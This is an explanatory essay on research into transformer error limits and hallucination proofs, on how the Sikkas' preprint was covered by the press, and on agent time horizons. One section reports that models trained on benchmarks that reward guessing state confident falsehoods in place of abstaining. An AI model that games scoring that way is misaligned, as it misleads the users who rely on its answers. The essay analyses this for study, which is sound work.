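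In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) proposed a more detailed explanation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts from eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list. A constant, independent error rate didn't fit the results well. They suggest that attention gives each earlier token a slightly wrong weight. In a text with many similar tokens, these errors tend to point the same way, so they build up as the text gets longer. Once the total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

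Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)). If a model is right half the time at length 100, the formula gives an accuracy of 94 percent at length 50 and 16 percent at length 200. A constant error rate per step would give 71 and 25 percent. Under the formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, without any change in how the network works.

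The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. If the explanation is right, collapse results largely from noise, and the amount of noise differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the other two models on every task.

### A million moves without a mistake

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by checking and repeating each step. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They work at the AI lab of the IT company Cognizant and at the University of Texas at Austin. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and gave it no tools.

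Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the standard procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and an ordinary program copied both into the prompt for the next call. The model therefore never had to read a long history of earlier moves.

In a trial on a sample of moves, the model got 0.22 percent wrong. At that rate it would make about 2,300 mistakes in the whole puzzle. The researchers therefore had the model choose each move at least three times, and accepted a move only when it was three votes ahead of every alternative. If the errors are independent, a wrong move would be accepted about once in 93 million moves, even if all the wrong answers agree. Over 1,048,575 moves, that gives a 99 percent chance of a perfect solution, compared with less than 1 percent for a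 lead of two votes.

The program also excluded from the vote any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, which included listing each of the twenty disks exactly once. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

Rejecting such answers was especially useful because the errors were not completely independent. On move 10,241, the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, and the program needed 18 votes to choose the right move. The full solution contained no mistakes.

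Meyerson and colleagues had projected a cost of about $3,500. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, they projected $9,400, because its slightly lower error rate didn't make up for its higher price. A small open-weight OpenAI model was the cheapest, at $1,700. In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B, the model whose operations the Sikkas had counted, got every sampled move wrong, even though it performs billions of operations per token, far more than a single move requires.

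The number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle with twice as many moves costs slightly more than twice as much to solve. If each call asked for several moves, an answer would be correct only if every move in it was, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

This may also help explain why supplying the procedure didn't help in Apple's study. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it too, but each call to the model had to apply it only once, to a position written out in full.

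Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) suggests using similar systems in hospitals, factories and governments. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the researchers divided the task into steps themselves and gave the model a procedure that determines every move. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If most answers share the same misunderstanding, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

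In a smaller experiment, the model also had to work out the steps itself. It split multiplication problems into simpler parts, and voted on how to split them and on each partial result. With enough votes, it was always right for five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of the time for six-digit numbers. This result is modest, since any calculator can solve these problems, but the researchers hadn't specified the steps in advance.

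### How far a token budget goes

The Sikkas are right that the token budget can be too small for a single answer. At ten tokens per move, just listing the million-move solution takes about 10.5 million tokens, about ten times as many as fit into the million-token context windows they mention. The largest puzzle whose solution fits into such a window has 16 disks.

Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by starting each call with a fresh prompt, so no single call came close to filling the context window. The total was much larger as a result. The model wrote about 1.7 billion tokens, with three answers per move and an average of 538 tokens per answer.

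Without a fixed window, the budget depends on money. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. At that price, using ten tokens per move would cost about $315 for twenty disks, $320,000 for thirty and $330 million for forty, not counting input tokens, votes or any other reasoning. Exponential growth soon makes any budget too small, as the Sikkas expect, but a task with 10,000 simple steps would cost only about $3. The budget argument is convincing for exponentially long tasks, but for others it depends on the number of steps and the price.

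### A computer inside a transformer

The Sikkas also argued that a reasoning model still uses the same basic operation for every token. In March 2026, the company Percepta showed that, with suitable weights, this operation can run ordinary computer programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that does this without calling any outside tool.

The programs are written in C. A compiler translates them into WebAssembly, a simple set of instructions such as "add the last two numbers". The transformer carries out these instructions one after another, writing the result of each. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3, then 5, then 8, and then a token that marks 8 as the output. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

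The network has seven layers and represents each token as a vector of 36 numbers. Based on the dimensions in the published code, its layers contain about 64,000 weights, compared with 2.8 billion in the layers of the Llama model. Percepta's team worked out which weights would make the network behave like a computer and set them directly, rather than training them on examples. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* had earlier described hand-programmed weights that make a fixed stack of layers, run in a loop, act as a simple computer.

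A computer must be able to look up what it last stored at a given memory address. In Percepta's network, attention does this with pairs of numbers. An entry at address j has the pair (2j, −j²), and a request for address i has the pair (i, 1). Attention multiplies the matching numbers in the two pairs and adds the results, giving each entry a score of 2ij − j², which is highest when j equals i. For a request for address 3, the entries at addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so attention picks the entry at address 3.

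Using only two numbers per lookup also makes the network fast. The pairs are points on a plane, and the entry with the highest score is always on the outer boundary of these points. A program that tracks the boundary can find that entry without comparing every one. After a million tokens, a lookup takes roughly twenty steps instead of a million. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The network also solved a famously difficult Sudoku in under three minutes by running a conventional Sudoku-solving program. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the blogger @austegard.com set out to validate the construction independently and accepts that a transformer can work this way.

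Percepta's network is a counterexample to the Sikkas' claim that reasoning models can't solve harder problems because their basic operation is unchanged. It produces each token with one pass through the same seven layers, but the number of passes depends on how long the program runs, not on the length of the prompt. The chain-of-thought theorem already implied this was possible, and Percepta has made it work at a practical speed.

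A trained language model may not be able to do the same. Percepta's network can't hold a conversation or decide which program to run, and training on text may never produce similar weights. Its attention heads also select a single best match, whereas ordinary models spread their attention over many tokens. Tzamos suggests adding such a network to a larger model to do exact calculations quickly, but says the effect of using two-number lookups throughout a large trained model is still unclear.

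For most purposes, a tool call would be simpler. At 30,000 tokens per second and five tokens per instruction, the network executes about 6,000 instructions per second, while an ordinary processor executes billions. Tzamos sees an advantage in transparency because every intermediate result appears in the model's output, though a conventional program can record its intermediate results too.

### Tests without tools in 2026

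Later tests also found that trained models fail at long exact computations when they have to do all the work in tokens. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine kinds of puzzle and again found that performance collapsed sharply as the puzzles grew.

Such results don't always show whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and then lost track of where the disks were. *LEAD* (2026) separates these errors by having the model write down the move and the resulting position at every step. It uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt and no tools.

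In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a test that models are very unlikely to have seen in training. The model has to reconstruct a random hidden formula one term at a time. A term fires if certain input bits are all 1, and the formula's output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms fire. The model gets the terms found so far and a new set of examples, and has to find the next term. It first has to cancel the effect of the known terms. For instance, if three known terms fire in an example and the output is 1, the new term can't have fired.

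About half of the known terms are active in each example, so with 200 known terms, the model has to check roughly 100 of them for every example before it can look for the new one. The researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms, so a failure can't be due to mistakes in earlier rounds.

The models' accuracy in finding the next term collapsed as the number of known terms grew, first in small models and later in the most capable ones. The researchers saw no such collapse in either group when the models could write and run code.

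This result supports part of the Sikkas' view of reasoning models. Even the most capable models tested could not reliably do a long calculation by writing it out, although a fairly simple program can do it quickly. But the difference code made is a reason not to extend the conclusion to agents that can run code.

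## Proofs that language models must sometimes be wrong, 2024 and 2025

News stories often confused the Sikkas' preprint with other results on hallucination. Those results make different assumptions and explain different errors, and some have nothing to do with how much a model can compute.

### The diagonal argument

The Sikkas cite one of these results. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a "formal world" as a rule that gives every question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in that world if it departs from the rule on even one question. They prove that for every language model there is a formal world in which it hallucinates.

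The proof uses the same trick as the time hierarchy theorem. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer is a whole number.

1. List all the models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Write each model's answer to each question in a table.
4. Go down the diagonal (model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on) and make the correct answer one higher than the model's answer.

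| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Correct answer | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Every model in the list is now wrong at least once. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version has its own row and its own wrong answer. To show that each model is wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose each correct answer so that it also differs from the answers of all earlier models. The numbers in the table already meet this condition, so model 1 is wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onward, and so on.

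The argument requires only that a computer could produce the list and the answers, so it covers a transformer, an old rule-based chatbot and any other program that always gives an answer. For the same reason, it reveals little about any of them. The correct answer to question 1 is 8 only because model 1 answers 7. If the model had answered 8, the correct answer would have been 9. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to reality because the formal world is part of the real one, but nobody chooses real-world facts to contradict a model's answers. A program that isn't in the list could even answer every question in the table correctly by following the four steps above.

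Their examples of hard problems are more convincing. One is listing all strings of a given length, which the Sikkas also use. Another is deciding whether a statement about whole numbers is true, when it involves only addition and comparison. Theorists proved in 1974 that the time this takes grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of an exponential function. The Sikkas' proof lacks this kind of lower bound. A third is deciding whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. No program can do this correctly in every case, however long it runs.

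Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem does not apply to models with outside knowledge or tools, because these models can learn about the correct answers from sources other than training examples. That is right for a model with access to a database that contains the answers. But a model combined with a calculator is still a program with definite outputs, so the diagonal argument applies to the combination too.

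### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the errors people see in practice. Even an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose half the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three words, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question longer than twenty words is wrong about infinitely many questions, but its users will ask one only about once in a million questions.

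The researchers strengthened the negative result by constructing a single world in which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. They also proved that even in such a world, enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. Their proof uses a trivial program, the "rote memorizer", which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, it has stored nearly every short question, and very long ones are rare.

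This takes an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form more than 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters. The proof also assumes that the training questions come from the same source as the users' questions and that all the stored answers are acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without making assumptions about language, and they don't recommend their memorizer for practical use. They conclude only that when hallucinations are a problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. Their list of possible causes includes computational complexity, so their reply doesn't affect the Sikkas' argument.

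### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied errors that come from missing information. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never seen the two compared, but it can't work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, because no rule determines that. Kalai and Vempala called such facts arbitrary and asked how often a model should be expected to get them wrong even if its training data contain no errors.

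They used Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the other 999 don't contain that birthday. So there is also about a 20 percent chance that the model has never seen the next birthday from the same source.

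The rest of the argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. It therefore states unseen birthdays about 20 percent of the time, with no information about the right dates. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false.

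The hallucination rate is therefore at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The exact bound subtracts a few corrections, including one for imperfect calibration and one for sample size. The sample-size correction is 0.7 percentage points for a million documents.

The result implies very different error rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the result does not explain the invented titles for which models were notorious. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. They also find no statistical reason for mistakes in arithmetic.

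More data may lower the share of facts that appear only once, but Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appear only once however large the collection gets. Suzuki and colleagues set this result aside as one about training data that differ from the real world. That is a misreading, because Kalai and Vempala assume that both come from the same source, and the errors arise from the finite size of the sample.

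Their definition of a fact is narrow, however. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is a statement that can occur in the kind of documents the model learns from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true.

### From generating to classifying

Kalai and Vempala's first proof left out prompts and the answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) included both and extended the argument to other kinds of error. The paper, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, links writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them.

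The researchers' proof uses a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen false ones. Any language model can take this test if its answer counts as "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers proved that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on the test. If it mislabels 10 percent of the statements, at least about 20 percent of what it writes will contain errors.

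A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead it to write false statements. If it labels a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a relatively high probability and will sometimes write it. If it labels a valid statement as false, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still has to produce low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text. Nearly all the low-probability statements available to it are false, so it will write false ones instead.

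How well a model does on the test depends on the subject. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows clear patterns, but they can only guess at unseen birthdays, which follow none. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but a model may not be able to apply it. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, which processes text as tokens rather than letters, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and got the right answer.

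Kalai and colleagues also list computational hardness as a cause of error. For example, a model asked to decrypt a securely encrypted message can't do so in a reasonable time, but "I don't know" is a valid reply.

### Why models keep guessing

The statistical argument applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then train them further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors persist after this stage because most tests reward guessing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

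OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last line below shows how they would score if each error subtracted one point.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Correct minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it makes nearly three times as many errors.

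Kalai and colleagues propose that tests specify a confidence threshold for answering and base the penalty for wrong answers on it. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, which is nine points at a threshold of 90 percent. A model that is 80 percent sure should then decline, because answering would lose it one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while a model that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point on average by answering.

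The paper by Kalai and colleagues claims that hallucinations are unavoidable only for base models, and OpenAI explicitly rejects the claim for language models in general, though a headline in *OpenAI Paper*, at the German technology site heise, called them "apparently unavoidable". Accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions can't be answered from any available information, but a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it doesn't contradict the lower bound because it isn't calibrated and doesn't try to imitate ordinary text. It would also be of little use for most purposes, so the practical problem is to get a model to abstain only when it should.

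### Hallucination rates in 2026

Since 2025, models have become much better at declining questions they would otherwise answer wrongly. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, in October 2026. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined. By that definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 99 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini's was 33 percent. On the new benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent.

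The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version that November, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, although the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. New models also don't always have lower rates than the ones before them. Claude Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain, which raised its rate by 14 points to 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its overall score still rose by 7 points.

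Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 percent within three hours on the day it announced the model. OpenAI later revised the figure again.

### Different causes and different remedies

The Sikkas wrote about limited computation. Xu and colleagues included problems that no program can solve, Kalai and Vempala studied missing information, and the 2025 paper added incentives. Each cause calls for a different remedy:

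| Cause of error | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | Finding the shortest route in a single pass | A longer chain of thought, or a program that does the calculation |
| Uncomputability | Deciding every question of first-order logic | Solving the cases that can be solved, and abstaining on the rest |
| Missing information | The birthday of someone the training data never mention | A search, a database, or a question to the user |
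| Incentives | Guessing because a blank earns nothing | Scoring that makes an error cost more than a blank |

A remedy for one cause of error may not fix another. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice with 300 items. A code interpreter can add up the items, but reasoning can't produce a bank account number the agent has never seen. The agent can look the number up in the company's records. If it isn't there, the agent should stop and ask, which it is more likely to do if its training didn't reward guessing.

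A model can avoid a false statement by abstaining, whatever the cause of the error would have been, but the task remains undone. For example, an agent that admits it can't find the shortest delivery route has told the truth but hasn't given the delivery company a route. The OpenAI paper therefore undermines the claim that models must state falsehoods, but not the Sikkas' separate claim that models can't do some tasks.

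## January 2026: how the preprint reached the headlines

The press ignored the preprint for six and a half months after the Sikkas posted it on 10 July 2025. On about 23 January 2026, the technology journalist Steven Levy wrote about it in Wired. Gizmodo published an article almost immediately, and Futurism followed within days. Bloggers were still repeating the paper's argument in April.

### A disappointing year for agents

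Levy's timing had more to do with agents than with complexity theory. Companies had promoted 2025 as the year of the AI agent. According to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025*, hopes were high partly because AI tools had become very good at programming by the end of 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI showed a user asking its Codex agent to modify a personal website. It seemed plausible that similar agents would soon help plan trips by comparing rates and amenities across websites. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

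After 2025 ended, commentators asked what had gone wrong with AI agents. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote a blog post titled *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* One reader answered that programming has far more structure than ordering plane tickets or negotiating the price of a house. The reader also thought coding agents were the better business, because they promise executives savings on staff. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had predicted a year earlier, in *ai agents hype versus reality redux*, that 2025 would bring only unreliable demos, although he thought agents would eventually be worth trillions.

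All of these explanations allow for better agents later. The Sikkas seemed to offer a reason why some of the problems would be permanent, and Levy presented their paper that way. In his opening lines, which Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* reproduces, he called 2025 "the year of talking about AI agents". He then asked when AI would run our lives and suggested that the answer might be "How about never?", a line from a New Yorker cartoon.

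### One interview, many articles

Gizmodo must have written its article quickly. A copy on another website, *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds* (2026), is time-stamped 04:27 GMT on 24 January, which was still the evening of the 23rd in the United States. Gizmodo credited Wired with bringing the paper to light, so Levy's Wired article was already out by then.

Futurism also credited Wired, and all its quotations of Vishal Sikka come from Levy's interview. Gizmodo quoted the paper but did not quote anyone who had written or read it. Neither article contains evidence on whether the proof is correct beyond what Wired had reported.

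Indian outlets, aggregators and video channels covered the story next. Some reposts contained very little of the original article. Global Digital Times' *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up* consists of Wired's headline, a picture and the subheading, which describes agents as "mathematically doomed to fail" and adds that the industry disagrees. It doesn't explain what the paper's proof was about.

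The British technology site The Register also covered the paper. Its article, as extracted in Briefly's *Keep it simple, stupid*, stays closer to the preprint than the other articles do.

### How the wording changed

In their abstract, Sikka and Sikka describe a limit that applies "beyond a certain complexity". Gizmodo, Futurism and The Register all repeated this phrase in their articles but left it out of their headlines.

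| Source | Headline, subheading or abstract | How the text introduces the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sikka and Sikka | Models are "incapable" of tasks "beyond a certain complexity" | "We show" |
| Wired | Agents are "mathematically doomed to fail" | The paper "purports" to show a limit |
| Gizmodo | Agents are "poised to hit a mathematical wall" | The study "claims to show mathematical proof" |
| Futurism | Agents are "mathematically incapable of doing functional work" | The paper "claims to mathematically prove" a limit |
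| The Register | Agentic tools "choke on complexity" | The paper "argues" that there is a limit |

The articles were more cautious than their headlines. Gizmodo and Futurism both ended their headlines with "finds" but wrote "claims" in the text. Gizmodo was less cautious at the end of its article, where it told readers who like equations that the study "may be the proof you need".

Futurism's headline is the furthest from the paper. Landymore wrote in the article that the level of complexity at which models fail is "pretty low". But the Sikkas never estimate how many operations it takes to book a trip or file a tax return, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether "functional work" exceeds the limit.

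Gizmodo may also have given readers too high an opinion of the mathematics. Its article mentions "quite a bit of complicated math", though the proof of the theorem is two sentences long. It then places the paper in a "mounting body of evidence" that includes Apple's puzzle study. Gizmodo said that study concluded that language models can't actually reason, a broader claim than the puzzle results support.

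The same article ends with doubts about Elon Musk's claim that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of 2026. There were good reasons to doubt it, but the Sikkas' limit isn't one of them, because people can't compare 60 quadrillion delivery routes in their heads either.

### Which qualifications survived

Landymore told readers that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Gizmodo did not mention this and called the paper a study that the Sikkas had "published". The AAAI 2026 label at Paper Notes would lead most readers to assume that reviewers had accepted the paper.

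Sikka's most important concession was also easy to miss. He told Levy that the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs" to overcome it. Futurism, which declared agents incapable in its headline, put this quotation at the very end of its article, and Gizmodo omitted it. The concession is the main reason to doubt the headline, since most agents are language models with other components around them.

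The Register kept a smaller qualification, the paper's statement that a model given too complex a task will "in general" respond incorrectly.

Gizmodo and Futurism both left out the paper's second claim, that one agent can't in general check another's work. The omission is strange in Futurism's case, because Landymore reported the industry's view that guardrails outside the model can filter out its errors, and the claim about checking is the closest the paper comes to a rebuttal. Futurism's article also moves straight from the Sikkas to OpenAI's work on confidently invented facts, without mentioning that the Sikkas use "hallucination" much more broadly.

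Vishal Sikka made some of the strongest statements. "There is no way they can be reliable," he told Levy about agents, and Futurism used the sentence as its subheading. He also agreed with Levy that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. The preprint doesn't mention nuclear power, and its example of agents managing industrial equipment refers to an article about Amazon's warehouse robots.

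### Who judged the mathematics

Levy admitted in his article that the science was beyond him. He instead gave readers the elder Sikka's credentials, including his time as chief executive of Infosys and on Oracle's board. Those are good reasons to listen to him on business software, but they don't help much in deciding whether a proof in complexity theory is right.

Levy asked Alan Kay, whom the Sikkas thank for advice and criticism, about the argument. Kay said it deserved comment from computational theorists, but Wired's article doesn't include a check by any of them. Levy's other sources, Tudor Achim of the AI company Harmonic and Himanshu Tyagi of Sentient, talked about making agents more reliable.

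Sikka and Sikka also thank Stanford logician John Etchemendy, Carolyn Talcott of the research institute SRI, and R. V. Guha of Microsoft. Being thanked doesn't mean they endorsed the paper, because authors also thank people who disagreed with them. None of the three commented in Wired, Gizmodo or Futurism.

A year earlier, Quanta Magazine (2025) had taken a different approach in covering research into the mathematical limits of transformers. It quoted Andrew Wilson, a machine learning expert at New York University who had no part in the study. It also reported that scientists had had some success in pushing transformers past these limits, but that the successes increasingly looked like short-term fixes. So the idea of a mathematical limit on transformers wasn't new to the press in January 2026, and some theorists had worked on it for years.

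The detailed criticism appeared where few people would see it. On the programmers' site Lobsters, the thread about the preprint had four points (votes from readers). In it, Hillel Wayne objected that the Sikkas confuse the computation needed to produce one token with the computation needed to produce a whole answer. Wayne said he had already "ranted" about the paper on LinkedIn and Bluesky and was trying to be more polite.

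Wayne was only partly successful. He pointed out that Varin Sikka had released the paper between high school and university, and saw no sign that he knew any computer science. He also guessed that Varin's father, Vishal, had played a small role "at best". Neither remark affects whether the proof works, and the second is doubtful because the preprint's submission record shows that Vishal uploaded all three versions, and he also defended the argument in Wired. Wayne's technical objections are much stronger.

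A user submitted the preprint to Hacker News, which has far more readers than Lobsters, on about 26 January. After an hour, the submission had two points and one comment, from a user who took the quadratic limit for granted.

These figures are too small, and were recorded too early, to measure how many programmers eventually read the paper. Neither Gizmodo nor Futurism mentioned any objection to the proof, so a news reader who wanted to know what was wrong with it would have had to look for a thread like Wayne's.

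### From a disputed claim to settled theory

No outlet appears to have published a correction or a later article in which a theorist examined the proof. The story continued to circulate in its January form. On 25 March, Arnold (2026) repeated Gizmodo's account on his blog in *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*, calling the "mathematical wall" a "computational brick wall".

A month later, the computer security site CipherWatch (2026) presented the result as rooted in theory "that has been settled since the 1960s". The time hierarchy theorem has been settled since 1965, but critics dispute its application to language models, which dates from July 2025.

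CipherWatch was more careful than the Sikkas were in their theorem in one respect, because it described the limit as a fixed amount of computation per token. It said a model gets no more computation for reconstructing a complicated cyberattack than for a three-word classification, which is roughly right for a single token but not for a whole answer.

The argument also reached Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform. *Human Checkpoints for Review and Judgment in the Age of AGI*, a user's post there, cites Gizmodo's article and argues that people should review what agents do and be able to trace their decisions. The post doesn't represent the Commission. Its advice is sensible regardless of the Sikkas' paper, since an agent that makes occasional mistakes needs review whether or not those mistakes are mathematically inevitable.

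### Later research

Not all researchers working on closely related questions have built on the preprint. In November 2026, Wu, Yuan and colleagues asked in *LLM Complexity* how far computational complexity theory can explain what language models do, which is very nearly the Sikkas' question. Their references include the 1965 paper by Hartmanis and Stearns and recent proofs that transformers can imitate Turing machines, but nothing by the Sikkas.

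Their results also make it harder to argue that a task's complexity predicts a model's failures. They gave five open-weight models twelve standard problems, such as sorting a list, with lists of 10 to 100 items and no tools. If problems with longer worst-case running times needed more reasoning, ranking the problems by running time should give about the same order as ranking them by the number of tokens the models wrote. The two rankings were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the five models scored between 0.01 and 0.21.

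Sorting, for example, takes only about n log n steps, well within the Sikkas' limit. The subset sum problem is to find out whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Yet with 80 items, one of the larger models needed more tokens to sort correctly half the time than to reach the same accuracy on subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a sorted list is long, so there are many places to make a mistake, while a model can often find a subset by trying a few plausible candidates.

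This is consistent with complexity theory, because a problem can be very hard in the worst case and still easy for most of the short lists people generate.

Wu and colleagues propose measuring difficulty directly instead. They cut off a model's reasoning at various points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, ask for an answer each time, and record how accuracy rises with the token budget. The resulting score runs from 0 for a task the model always solves, even with the smallest budget, to 1 for a task it never solves. If a model always failed with fewer than 4,000 tokens and always succeeded with more, the task would score about 0.5, because the budgets are on a logarithmic scale, where 4,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 16,000.

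They also applied this measure to nine sets of questions about airline baggage fees, basketball trades and tax rules, which are much closer to the work companies want agents to do. The sets' difficulty rankings were similar across the five models, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. A company could run a test like this on its own tasks without knowing their complexity classes.

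## What AI agents did in 2026, set against the claimed limit

Sikka and Sikka don't say how hard a job an agent could manage, but they do write that one can think of a model's "intelligence" as bounded by the number of operations it performs. Read as a prediction, this means agents should stop improving early, because the limit, N²·d, depends only on the length of the prompt and of the vectors, and better training doesn't raise it. Sikka and Sikka considered writing and checking software an especially pertinent case, and this is also the work on which researchers have measured agents most carefully.

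### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent with tools then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

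An agent's two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of work whose steps depend on one another, while the Sikkas' limit concerns the amount of computation. No formula converts one into the other, but a low ceiling on what agents can do should still stop the horizon from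 rising.

### From one hour to 27

The horizon has risen quickly. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figure for its successor.

| Date | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best models | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
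| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

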